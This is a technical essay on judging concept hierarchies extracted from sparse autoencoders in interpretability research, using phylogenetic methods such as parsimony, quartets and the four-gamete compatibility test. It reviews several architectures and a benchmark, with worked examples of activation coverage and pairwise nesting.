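# Validating extracted concept hierarchies with methods from phylogenetic tree reconstruction

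## The problem of inferring a hidden tree

A concept hierarchy orders concepts from general to specific, such as animal above bird and bird above owl. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, extract such hierarchies from models' inner activity. They do this because a flat list of thousands of concepts is hard to search, and because someone who wants to change how a model treats birds would rather adjust one general concept than forty specific ones. The true hierarchy, if the model has one, is hidden, and there is usually no known correct version to check an extracted one against.

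Evolutionary biologists have faced the same difficulty for decades, because they can examine living species but not the branching history behind them. Phylogenetics, the field that reconstructs this history, has theorems on when a method recovers the true tree, known conditions under which it produces a false one, and tests for both. Much of this theory concerns trees and data in general, so it would apply to things other than organisms. Concept hierarchies are an obvious place to try it, though no published study appears to have run the whole set of tests on one.

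### Trees from data that contain no tree

The usual way to get a tree from a table of similarities is agglomerative clustering. As *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (Wu, Bien and Panigrahi, 2025) describes it, the procedure starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest dissimilarity until one group remains. It produces a tree whatever the dissimilarities are, even if they are random. For example, the six pairs formed from the words owl, invoice, Tuesday and granite could be randomly assigned dissimilarities of 0.35 for invoice and granite, 0.41 for owl and Tuesday, and between 0.58 and 0.77 for the rest. The algorithm would pair invoice with granite, then owl with Tuesday, then join the two pairs. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) likewise notes that a clustering run that produces a tree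 diagram does not necessarily produce a nested partition of the items.

Random data often produces a single best tree, so finding one is little evidence that the data contain a real hierarchy. Hillis and Huelsenbeck (1992), in *Signal, Noise, and Reliability in Molecular Phylogenetic Analyses*, tested this on 8,000 tables of random traits. They scored trees by parsimony, which prefers the tree that needs the fewest changes of trait to account for the table. For nine species, which allow 135,135 different trees, a single tree came out best nearly half of the time with 50 random two-state traits and over 70% of the time with 500, so a larger table of noise made a unique winner more likely. The winning margin was not much help either, because with 500 traits the best tree could beat the runner-up by six changes and still fall within the range that noise produces. Noise can also favour some tree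 shapes over others. According to *Maximum Parsimony and the Skewness Test*, two random traits on six species favour trees in which the leaves branch off one at a time over symmetrical ones.

Getting the same tree on every run doesn't show that the data support it. *Short branch attraction in phylogenomic inference under the multispecies coalescent* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested two standard programs on four identical DNA sequences, which contain no information about grouping. Most such programs have to output a tree that splits in two at every junction. Three such trees exist for four species, and each should have come up a third of the time. PhyML returned the same tree in every run, and RAxML returned that tree in about half of its runs.

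### Activations and features

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often rewrite these with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations. On any input, a few features are active, or fire, while the rest stay at zero. A feature that fires on pictures of birds gets the label "bird".

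The dictionary doesn't specify a hierarchy among its features. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, built hierarchies for most of the SAEs they compared by linking features according to how often one fires when another does. In an example from CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, a bird feature sits above chickens, and chickens sit above roosters, hens and eggs. Angels also sit under birds, probably because of the wings and feathers. A "pool" feature covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables.

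Grouping angels with birds is wrong as zoology but may be accurate about CLIP, and the "pool" grouping plausibly reflects captions that use one word for two kinds of thing. A sensible-looking branch may also be an accident of the method. Plausibility to a human reader is therefore weak evidence of whether a hierarchy is accurate about the model, yet much of the field's evidence has been of this kind. Grandien and colleagues found that the field had no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy and relied heavily on illustrative examples.

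### Clades, splits and quartets

*Tracing evolutionary links between species* (Steel, 2014) defines a hierarchy as a collection of groups in which any two are either disjoint or nested. Cats and dogs are disjoint groups, and both are nested inside mammals. If a hierarchy includes the whole set and each item as its own group, it corresponds to exactly one rooted tree, and every rooted tree corresponds to one such hierarchy. The items are the tree's leaves, or end points. All branches lead away from the root, and the leaves below any one branch form a clade. Checking every pair of groups is enough to show that they all fit on one tree.

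Most methods that build trees from data produce unrooted trees. Cutting one branch of an unrooted tree divides the leaves into two groups, called a split, but does not show which group is the clade. If every junction joins three branches, a tree with *n* leaves has 2*n* − 3 branches, and the root could lie on any of them. This matters for concept hierarchies, because without a root no concept is the parent or child of another. Biologists often root a tree by adding an outgroup, a species they already know to be a distant relative of the others, and placing the root on the branch that leads to it.

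An unrooted tree needs at least four leaves to carry any information. Four leaves can pair up in three ways, ab|cd, ac|bd and ad|bc, and biologists call each of these a quartet. The only other possibility is the star tree, in which all the leaves meet at one point and form no groups. The quartets inside a larger tree determine the whole tree, so results about four leaves also bear on larger trees. Checking every possible tree does not scale, because there are 15 fully branching rooted trees for four leaves, about 34 million for ten and more than 10³⁸ for thirty.

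### How a tree produces data

A claim that a method finds the true tree depends on a model of how trees produce data. In the simplest model, which Steel sets out, a trait has two states and starts at the root in either one with equal probability. Along each branch, the trait flips with some probability below one half, independently of the other branches, and each leaf has the state that reaches it. Every other trait goes through the same process independently on the same tree.

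Suppose the true tree is ab|cd and the flip probability is 0.1 on each of its five branches. By Steel's formulas, 8.0% of traits then put a and b in one state and c and d in the other, matching the tree. Each of the two false pairings appears in only 1.6% of traits, because it needs at least two flips. In the remaining 89%, all four leaves agree or one differs from the other three, and parsimony cannot use these traits to choose a pairing. Conflict between traits therefore does not refute a tree, since even with a real tree and no measurement error, 29% of the traits that split the leaves two and two pair them wrongly.

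A false pairing might be chosen by chance when there are only twenty traits, but this is practically impossible with twenty thousand. A method is statistically consistent if its answer converges on the true tree as data grow. Steel recounts Joseph Felsenstein's 1978 proof that parsimony can instead converge on a wrong tree, by joining two branches that share little beyond having changed a lot, an error now known as long-branch attraction. Maximum likelihood, which picks the tree that makes the observed data most probable, is consistent under certain conditions, and so are some methods that work from distances. But consistency guarantees the right tree only with unlimited data, and Liu and colleagues show that likelihood can still be biased towards a wrong tree when sequences are of ordinary length.

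### Two ways to put concepts on a tree

Concepts can enter this framework by two routes, and they call for different tests.

One route takes inputs as leaves. Each feature is then a trait with the states active and inactive, and the inputs on which it fires are its proposed clade. An invented example with five picture captions:

| Input | animal | bird | owl | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barn owl at noon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
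| owl hunting after dark | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| robin on a fence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon in a river | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| oak under the stars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The owl inputs lie inside the bird inputs, and the bird inputs lie inside the animal inputs, so these three features fit on a rooted tree. The night feature does not fit, because it shares one input with bird and neither group contains the other. It is still a valid feature, but it cuts across the taxonomy, as many useful concepts do. In real features, nesting is a matter of degree, and a natural measure of it is activation coverage, the share of a child's active inputs on which the proposed parent is also active. In this table, bird covers owl completely and night covers half of it. Rooting the tree takes little extra work with this approach, since inactivity is the natural default state. However, the approach is vulnerable to feature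 absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one fires in its place. If bird were inactive on both owl captions, the tree would put owls outside the birds.

The other route takes concepts as leaves. It represents owl, robin, salmon and oak as vectors, computes the distance between every pair, and looks for a tree on which the branch lengths between any two leaves add up to their distance. Distances that fit a tree in this way are called tree distances, and they can be identified by the four-point condition, a rule about sets of four leaves. This route requires no SAE and works on ordinary word vectors, but the resulting tree is usually unrooted and its junctions are unnamed. Calling the point where owl and robin meet "bird" is a further claim that requires its own evidence.

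### Where the analogy is weak

Species have a common history, and a flip on a branch represents a past change in a trait. Concepts in a model have no ancestors in this sense, so a branch between two of them can only summarise how they differ, and the account of flipping traits becomes a statistical description that may or may not fit the features. Two of its assumptions look doubtful for SAEs. The first is that both states are equally common, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most inputs. The second is that traits are independent, whereas SAE training limits how many features fire together, so one feature's activity can suppress another's. Theorems that rest on these assumptions can't be carried over to SAEs until someone has checked how much the assumptions matter.

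Concepts can also have several parents. Grandien and colleagues define a concept hierarchy as a graph that permits this, and WordNet, the hand-built database of word meanings that many studies use as a reference, has the same structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) had to convert WordNet into a tree before measuring distances on it, and chose parents that made the hierarchy as deep as possible. A different rule could have given a different "true" tree. Evolution doesn't always form a tree either, because species can hybridize and genes can pass between lineages, so phylogenetics also has methods for networks.

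A less obvious mismatch is the number of children per parent. Biologists usually take a junction with three or more children to mean that the order of branching is uncertain, but such junctions are normal in a concept hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues tabulated hierarchies of CLIP features for five kinds of SAE, and in four of them parents had between 13 and 17 children on average. A program that allows only two-way junctions would have to add 14 groupings beneath a parent with 16 children, and there are about six quadrillion ways to do so.

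The last difference may be an advantage for concepts. Data on ancestral species are mostly unavailable, so phylogenetic methods generally assume that only the leaves are observed. In a concept hierarchy, an SAE may have a recordable feature for an internal point such as "bird". *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) develops consistent methods for trees in which observed variables may sit anywhere, and applies them to words from newsgroup posts. In this framework a hidden point needs at least three neighbours, since otherwise the data cannot distinguish a tree that has it from one that does not. An unobserved "bird" whose only neighbours were "animal" and "owl" would therefore be undetectable, but recording a bird feature would make the chain testable.

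### Fit, correctness and use

People who ask whether an extracted hierarchy is real may mean any of three things.

They may be asking whether any tree fits the data. Biologists call the degree to which data fit a tree "treelikeness". Months of the year are a counterexample. Nava and Wyart describe earlier work in which attributes such as the seasonality of months give rise to circles in word vectors. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, pairing January with April and July with October is exactly as good as pairing January with October and April with July, but a clustering program will still break the tie and draw a tree. The question also needs limits on what counts as a tree model because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a star whose hidden centre can take 2ᵐ states can reproduce any statistics among *m* on-off variables. For ten such features, a centre with 1,024 states would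 fit any data perfectly, so the fit would not be evidence that the data are treelike.

Or they may mean whether this tree is the right one, a question that has an answer only if some tree fits. The extracted tree has to be judged against how the model's own concepts are organised. If it were judged against zoology, the angels would count as an error by definition. The error to look for is spurious nesting, a parent-child relation in the extracted hierarchy that the model's concepts do not have. Consistency theorems, controls with a known answer and measures of support for single branches are all relevant to finding it.

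Or they may mean whether the model uses the hierarchy when it computes its output. Phylogenetics offers no way to test this, because a species does not use its family tree. Nor would extracting a correct tree show that the model uses it. Nava and Wyart prove that if words closer together in WordNet occur together more often in text, the main directions of variation in simple word vectors will separate broad branches first and finer ones later. They find this pattern in word2vec, a method that learns vectors from word co-occurrence, and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. A correct tree could therefore be a by-product of word statistics, even if no part of the model is devoted to hierarchy.

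*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models encode hierarchical relations and whether those relations are behaviourally relevant. Testing behavioural relevance requires intervening on the model. One prediction, which Nava and Wyart take from earlier work by Park and colleagues, is that pushing a representation from bird towards fish should change which animal the model describes without changing the probability that it describes an animal.

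## How concept hierarchies are extracted from models

Ordinary SAEs are trained without a hierarchy. Training reduces the squared error between an activation vector *x* and the weighted sum of feature vectors that approximates it, while limiting how many features may be active. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

Some researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first and then search for parent-child links among its features. Others build the links into the SAE, either fixing them before training or revising them during it. This affects what later tests can reveal, because a link that the architecture enforces will pass some tests regardless of what the model's concepts are like.

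### Links computed from conditional activation

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, looked for pairs in which one feature is nearly always active when the other is. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's representations of about two billion image patches, with 12 features active per patch on average. For every pair of features they then computed

*C*(*p*, *c*) = (total activation of *c* on patches where *p* is also active) ÷ (total activation of *c* on all patches)

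and made *p* a parent of *c* wherever this reached 0.75. The formula is activation coverage with strong activations of the child counting for more than weak ones. Suppose an owl feature fires on four patches with strengths 6, 5, 4 and 1, and a bird feature is active on all but the last. Plain coverage is 3/4, but the weighted figure is 15/16, or 0.94. If bird were missing from the strongest patch instead, the weighted figure would be 10/16, about 0.63, and there would be no link.

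Using patches instead of whole images avoids links between things that merely share a scene, such as cows and the fields they stand in, which occupy different patches. The links still mix subtypes with parts, since Wittenmayer and colleagues count both a leatherback turtle and a turtle's shell as children of "turtle". They set the threshold by eye, taking the lowest value at which the hierarchies showed no spurious children, so the graph already reflects human judgement of what is plausible. The formula also allows loops, because two features that fire on almost the same patches cover each other, making each the other's parent. In practice the graphs usually had no loops, though many features could have several parents.

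To check the direction of the links, the team showed GPT-5.5 example images for 1,000 linked pairs and asked which concept, if either, was the parent. GPT-5.5 found no coherent concept in at least one of the two features in 273 pairs, and identified no clear direction in another 351. It agreed with the graph on 300 of the remaining 376, which gives the published accuracy of 80%, but those 300 are only 30% of the links sampled. Human raters were more favorable, rating most linked pairs mostly or fully related, but this doesn't show that one concept is the parent of the other, since siblings are also related. The raters also saw 110 random pairs, but the team excluded anyone who scored a random pair above 3 out of 5, so those pairs can't serve as an independent baseline.

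Grandien and colleagues built their graphs with the same formula and a stricter threshold of 0.9. Before linking features, they dropped those that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because conditional probabilities for such rare features are unreliable. After linking the rest, they removed top-level features with fewer than five descendants and any feature whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary. Features with that many children are usually noisy and fire almost everywhere. Finally, they applied transitive reduction, which deletes redundant direct links. For example, if animal is a parent of bird and bird is a parent of owl, it deletes the direct link from animal to owl.

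With perfect nesting, the reduction loses no information: if owl fires only when bird does, and bird fires only when animal does, then owl fires only when animal does. This doesn't hold with a threshold of 0.9, because animal may be inactive on 10% of the inputs where bird fires. If owls make up less than 10% of those inputs, animal may be inactive on all of the owls. Owl would then sit two steps below animal in the graph even though the two features never fire together. A long path in such a graph is therefore weaker evidence of nesting than any single link on it.

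### Links between dictionaries of different sizes

A small dictionary has room only for broad features, while a larger one trained on the same activations has narrower ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used this difference to draw trees of features for a small language model trained on children's stories. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 features. For a feature A in one dictionary and B in the next larger one, they computed the cosine similarity between the two features' activations on the tokens where B was active. They multiplied this by the ratio of B's maximum activation to A's, and made B a child of A if the result exceeded 0.6. They then found B's children in the next dictionary the same way. Features often had several parents, so the team kept only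 the most similar one for readability. They offered the trees as an aid to exploration, not as a full account of the model's structure.

The 0.6 threshold on this measure, called masked cosine similarity, is more lenient than it looks. If both features always fire at the same strength and the parent A is active on a share *s* of the child B's tokens, the similarity is √*s*. The parent can therefore reach 0.6 with *s* = 0.36, missing 64% of its child's tokens. When Grandien and colleagues replaced conditional activation with masked cosine similarity, coverage in the resulting graphs was indeed substantially lower.

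### Training that encourages general features

The main proposal of Bussmann and colleagues is a way to get broad and narrow features in one dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has dictionaries inside dictionaries. The version for the language model Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 features in a fixed order, with cut-offs after 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimises a sum of five errors, one for each cut-off and one for the full dictionary:

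loss = Σₘ ‖*x* − (reconstruction of *x* from the first *m* features)‖²

The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions and must produce one of them without the other features, so they come to represent things that occur widely. The last 34,816 contribute only to the fifth and can specialise. The drawbacks of nesting are modest. With 40 features active per token, the SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72% for a similar SAE without nesting, and training took about 50% longer.

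This nesting puts features in a rough order from general to specific but doesn't link them. Any relation between a bird feature in the first group and an owl feature in the last has to be computed separately. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting keeps early features general but does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. Two runs on one model could therefore yield different hierarchies.

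Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) nest the sparsity limit instead of the dictionary. In the configuration that Grandien and colleagues tested, all 6,144 features are available at every limit. The SAE reconstructs each input from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, doubling the number up to 4,096, and finally from all of them. Training minimises a weighted sum of the eight errors, with the most weight on the sparsest reconstruction. The looser limits leave room for both an owl feature and a bird feature, which may help both stay active on the same picture.

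The EWG-SAE of Li and Ren (2025) divides the dictionary into separate groups of 64 to 2,112 features and penalises activity least in the smallest group. Features in that group can therefore fire often and be general. As with both Matryoshka designs, the links between features have to be worked out afterwards.

Matching-pursuit SAEs, by contrast, discourage similar features from firing together. They reconstruct an activation one feature at a time. Each step picks the feature whose vector best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that feature's contribution. Suppose the bird and owl vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and an activation equals the owl vector. Computing both features directly from that activation would give owl a value of 1 and bird a value of 0.8. Matching pursuit picks owl first, which leaves no remainder, so bird stays at zero. If bird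 never fires alongside owl, conditional activation cannot link the two features, however closely the concepts are related in the model.

### Links built into the architecture

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the H-SAE, in which the links between parent and child features exist before training starts. The top level is an ordinary SAE that keeps its 32 strongest features on each token. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE, called an expert, with 16 or 64 child features. The expert runs only when its parent is active. It projects the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, keeps the strongest child, and projects that child's contribution back. The reconstruction is the sum of the active parents and their chosen children.

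The design follows a geometric account of concepts in which "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a smaller vector for what sets corgis apart. To keep parent features from only turning their children on and off, the loss includes a second error term, weighted at 0.1, for reconstructing the activation from the top level alone. Training determines what each child means, but not how many children a parent has or how deep the hierarchy goes. As evidence that the hierarchy is semantic, Muchane and colleagues rely on examples from Gemma 2-2B, such as a "marriage" feature with children for divorce and engagement, or "Bay Area" with a child for Stanford. They publish hundreds of these examples but don't report how many of the links make sense.

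*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also enforces the links but can revise them. It arranges features in layers and assigns each feature one parent from any earlier layer, or an imaginary root if it has none. A gate sets a feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so a feature can fire only if all its ancestors are active. The loss, like that of a Matryoshka SAE, trains the first layer to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers to reconstruct it together, and so on. Cao and colleagues prove that this loss and the gate together keep a parent's vector aligned with its child's concept. They add the loss because coverage alone can link unrelated concepts.

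With a gate, a child whose parent rarely fires receives almost no training, so the Tree SAE reallocates children from time to time. For each possible parent, it adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs where that parent was active and divides the total by the parent's number of children to get each child's share. It then seeks the allocation that makes the smallest share as large as possible. If three parents have totals of 60, 30 and 10 and there are six children to place, four go to the first parent and two to the second, which gives each child a share of 15. A child placed under the third parent would have a share of at most 10. The algorithm moves toward this allocation by reassigning only "dead" children, which have not fired for more than 10 million tokens.

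A dead feature gets its new parent because there is a lot of error there, not because the two are similar in meaning. Any similarity has to develop in later training, so the assignment itself is not evidence for the link, although the link may still be correct.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, describe a third architecture, the HSAE, which is different from the H-SAE. It learns what they call a feature forest, a set of separate trees. They train four SAEs side by side on Gemma 2-2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and link features in neighbouring dictionaries. An extra loss term penalises the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's. Training also randomly swaps some parents for their children, at a perturbation rate of 5%, so that either can replace the other in the reconstruction. Every 5,000 steps, training reassigns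 each feature to the most similar parent in the next smaller dictionary, except for the 20% of features with the weakest matches, which get no parent.

Unlike the gated designs, the forest lets a child fire while its parent is silent, so coverage still has to be measured. Luo and colleagues compared the forest with independently trained SAEs whose features they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. The forest did better on coverage and on how closely a parent's activity matched the combined activity of its children. The match is measured as a distance, so lower is better, and the forest scored 21.3, against 29.7 without the extra loss term and about 22.2 without the random swaps. Part of that advantage was expected, since the loss term trains for this kind of agreement. A more telling result is that a language model judge that saw only example texts also accepted more of the forest's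 links as real hierarchical relations.

The 20% rule is somewhat suspect because it always assigns a parent to 80% of the features below the top level, even if none of the available parents is a good match. It would produce a forest of the same size from features with no hierarchy among them.

### What the methods guarantee in advance

| Method | Where the links come from | What holds before any test |
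|---|---|---|
| Conditional-activation graph | Computed after training | Weighted coverage at or above the threshold |
| Masked cosine similarity, as drawn for the children's-story model | Computed after training | Similarity above the threshold; one parent at most |
| Matryoshka, EWG and matching-pursuit SAEs | Nowhere, until one of the procedures above supplies them | Nothing about links |
| H-SAE | Fixed before training | Complete coverage; two levels; a set number of children per parent; one selected child per active parent |
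| Tree SAE | Revised during training to even out error | Complete coverage; one parent at most |
| Feature forest | Revised during training by similarity | One parent at most; four levels at most; 80% of lower features have a parent |

High coverage in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE therefore reflects the gate rather than the model under study. The same problem applies, less severely, to links found afterwards, since a graph that admits only links with coverage above 0.9 will have high average coverage. An informative test has to measure something that neither the architecture nor the selection rule already determines.

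A tree of features is also not a tree of inputs, in which any two groups must be disjoint or nested. An H-SAE has 32 top-level features active on each token, and any two of those share at least that token. To fit on one tree, all 32 would have to form a single chain, each containing the next. Features for marriage, past tense and the Bay Area plainly don't nest this way, just as "night" and "bird" didn't among the picture captions. Phylogenetic tests that take inputs as leaves can probably be applied only within the descendants of one parent, if at all.

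### The benchmark of Grandien and colleagues

To make the methods comparable, Grandien and colleagues defined seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific concepts, and a way to measure each one without human labels.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Average similarity between the inputs on which a feature fires, weighted by how strongly it fires (the monosemanticity score) |
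| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links in which the parent has a lower monosemanticity score than the child |
| Sibling similarity | Average cosine similarity between the typical inputs of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | Activation coverage |
| Activation dominance | Where both are active, how often the parent is at least as strong as the child |
| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
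| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the strength of the parent and that of its strongest child, over inputs with an active child |

Some of these can have exceptions. For example, a picture of an egg can be clearer evidence of "egg" than of "chicken", so the parent should dominate on average but doesn't have to every time.

They trained six types of SAE three times each, from different random starting points, on each of three encoders: CLIP; DINOv2, which learned from images without text; and the language-and-image model Gemma-4 E2B. The images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graphs and another 500,000 to score them. Each SAE had 6,144 features, or 6,137 in the case of the H-SAE, with 64 active at a time. Only the H-SAE came with its own links, so the other five got theirs from the conditional-activation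 graph. The averages for CLIP were:

| SAE | Features in graph | Links | Parents | Maximum depth | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 225 | 3.67 | 80 |
| EWG | 974 | 2,641 | 168 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 99 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,372 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 361 | 2.00 | 0 |
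| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Most of these hierarchies have about two levels, with a flat list of children under each top-level feature, so there is little branching order for phylogenetic methods to test.

Only the H-SAE's graph is a tree, meaning that every feature below the top has exactly one parent. Features below the top have an average of 1.5 parents in the TopK SAE's graph, 2.1 in the nested sparsity graph and 3.2 in the EWG graph. Any method that outputs a tree would have to discard a third of the TopK links and about two thirds of the EWG links.

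Nested sparsity stands out for the depth of its hierarchies, especially on CLIP, where 34% of its features lay at depth three or more, compared with 4% for the TopK SAE. The figures were 20% and 3% on Gemma-4, and 16% and 12% on DINOv2. The deeper levels may add fewer distinct concepts than their number suggests. Grandien and colleagues found that specificity changed clearly between the first and second levels but little below that. About 1,700 of the CLIP features overlapped with their closest sibling on more than half of the inputs where either fired. This overlap is between siblings, but near-copies could also produce depth. If one feature fires on 1,000 inputs, another on 850 of those and a third on 720 of the 850, a threshold of 0.9 yields a chain of three levels for what may be one concept.

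The TopK SAE, which has no hierarchical training, scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. However, its parent features usually fired without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. Both Matryoshka designs improved on this, nested sparsity more than nested dictionaries. The features in the nested dictionaries' graphs, though, were hardly more coherent than random sets of images. EWG brought no real gain over TopK. In all the methods, many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly, which is a graded form of feature absorption.

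The H-SAE's architecture ensured high coverage and refinement but did not help with hierarchical abstractness, which was close to zero. In almost every link, the child was less specific than its parent. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the children, many of which fired on images with nothing obvious in common, rather than to the idea of a built-in hierarchy. Their H-SAE had 361 experts and learned from image embeddings, whereas Muchane and colleagues used up to about 16,000 experts on language-model activations, so the failure may not carry over to that setting. Still, the result shows that a hierarchy can have perfect coverage without being meaningful.

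Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions on CLIP, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained against 11% for TopK, but it produced no hierarchy. On Gemma-4, it produced a single parent with its children in two of the three runs and nothing in the other. With masked cosine similarity, it produced a graph of 504 features on CLIP, but the graph's coverage averaged only 0.12 and its abstractness 0.03. An empty graph is less misleading than one with such low scores, but it does not show that CLIP lacks a hierarchy, because the training method suppresses the joint activity from which the graph is built.

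The sizes of the graphs varied little across the three runs. For example, the TopK graph on CLIP had 2,120 features, with a standard deviation of 42. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process, but the counts only support a claim about graph size. Two runs can each produce 225 parents without sharing a single parent-child pair, and the H-SAE's counts are fixed in advance. Showing that a hierarchy is stable would require matching features between runs and counting the links that recur.

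The choices made in building the graph had limited effect on the comparison of SAE types. Changing the threshold mainly altered coverage, the correlation between parent and child strengths, and the size of the graph, which shrank noticeably at very high thresholds. The order of the SAE types stayed largely the same. Omitting the pruning steps enlarged some graphs and lowered their scores, and transitive reduction affected only nested sparsity. These checks used averages over thousands of links, so many individual links could have changed even where the averages stayed stable.

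Another score, cophenetic correlation, comes from conventional clustering. It measures how well the heights at which a tree joins items agree with the items' original similarities. The version adapted for feature graphs compares the similarity of two features with the depth of their lowest shared ancestor. Nested sparsity scored 0.25, TopK 0.19 and EWG 0.02. The highest score accounts for only about 6% of the variation, but a high correlation would be hard to achieve in a graph with two levels because it has so few possible depths.

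Finally, Grandien and colleagues tested their measures on the class hierarchy of the image collection ImageNet, which is known to be correct. They treated each class as a feature that is active on exactly the images in that class. Abstractness was 0.94 and sibling similarity was 0.86. This confirms that a good hierarchy can score well, but leaves open whether a bad one would score badly. Suppose photographs of owls have an average similarity of 0.7 to one another, as do photographs of invoices, while the similarity between an owl and an invoice averages only 0.3. A meaningless parent made of equal numbers of both would score about 0.5, lower than either child, so both links would count as correctly ordered. Sibling similarity should help identify such a parent, but only when compared with a suitable baseline, because the average similarity between features on CLIP ranged from 0.58 in the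 EWG-SAE to 0.85 in the H-SAE.

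## Testing whether features are nested

Placing "owl" below "bird" in a hierarchy implies that every input that activates the owl feature also activates the bird feature. Biologists have an exact test of whether a set of such relations can all hold in one tree, and it applies to features if inputs are treated as the leaves. Activation coverage, the measure used for most extracted hierarchies, is a looser version of that test and sometimes accepts a parent feature that is unrelated to its child.

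### When features fit on one tree

*Persistent Phylogeny* (Gusfield, 2015) starts from a table of ones and zeros with a row for each species and a column for each trait. A perfect phylogeny for the table is a rooted tree with one leaf per species. Each trait appears on exactly one branch, and each species has exactly the traits on the path from the root to its leaf. This means that each trait arose once and no species lost it. For an SAE, inputs correspond to species and features correspond to traits.

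The sets of inputs that activate any two features on such a tree must be nested or disjoint, as in Steel's definition of a hierarchy. Identical sets count as nested.

This condition is also sufficient, because we can build a tree from any features that meet it. We take the features in order from most to least active and put each one directly below the smallest earlier feature that contains it, or below the root if none does. If two earlier features both contain the new one, they share inputs, so one must lie inside the other. The new feature therefore never has two unrelated candidate parents.

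Checking a pair of features takes only a count of patterns. For each input, write the state of feature A followed by the state of feature B, which gives 11, 10, 01 or 00. If the features are disjoint, 11 never occurs. If B lies inside A, 01 never occurs, and if A lies inside B, 10 never occurs. A pair therefore fails only when 11, 10 and 01 all occur, and Gusfield calls such a pair conflicted. An invented example with six captions:

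| Input | music | jazz | piano | cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trumpet solo in a jazz club | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| jazz pianist at a late set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Schubert sonata on a grand piano | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| choir rehearsing in a church | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| soup on a stove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| parked lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four features form six pairs:

| Pair | 11 | 10 | 01 | Result |
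|---|---|---|---|---|
| music, jazz | 2 | 2 | 0 | nested |
| music, piano | 2 | 2 | 0 | nested |
| jazz, piano | 1 | 1 | 1 | conflict |
| music, cooking | 0 | 4 | 1 | disjoint |
| jazz, cooking | 0 | 2 | 1 | disjoint |
| piano, cooking | 0 | 2 | 1 | disjoint |

Because jazz and piano conflict, no single tree can fit all four features. Dropping either jazz or piano would leave three that fit, and the table gives no reason to drop one rather than the other. Biologists sometimes resolve such conflicts by looking for the largest set of traits that are all compatible, a task set out in *The Largest Compatible Subset Problem for Phylogenetic Data*. This approach is less attractive for concepts, since it would mean deleting a good feature such as piano just to make the others fit a tree.

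### The four-gamete test and noisy tables

Geneticists use nearly the same rule, called the four-gamete test, to find pairs of DNA sites that cannot share a tree. *SiFit* (Zafar, Tzen et al., 2017) states it for unrooted trees, where a pair conflicts only if all four patterns occur, including 00. *A model-free method for genealogical inference without phasing* (Martin, 2025) explains that the other three patterns are enough when researchers know the ancestor was 00, because that pattern existed at the root even if no sampled chromosome still has it. The choice between the two versions rarely matters for SAE features, because they are inactive on most inputs and some input will almost always show 00 for any pair.

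The exact test is too strict for real measurements. Zafar and colleagues ran it on mutations in single cells from two patients with colorectal cancer, where the cells certainly had a common ancestry. In one patient, 1,847 of 2,926 pairs of sites (63%) showed all four patterns, and in the other, 104 of 120 pairs (87%) did. Measurement errors, samples that accidentally contained two cells, and mutations that arose twice or later disappeared can all cause this. *Tree inference for single-cell data* describes the same problem in simulations based on a known tree. Once the data contained errors, very few tables were free of conflicts, and none with more than 45 samples was.

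Larger tables make this worse, because one stray input is enough to create a conflict. Suppose every owl input belongs under bird, but the bird feature has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. With 100 owl inputs, the chance of no misses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000, it is about 0.00004, so a correct link would almost certainly fail the test.

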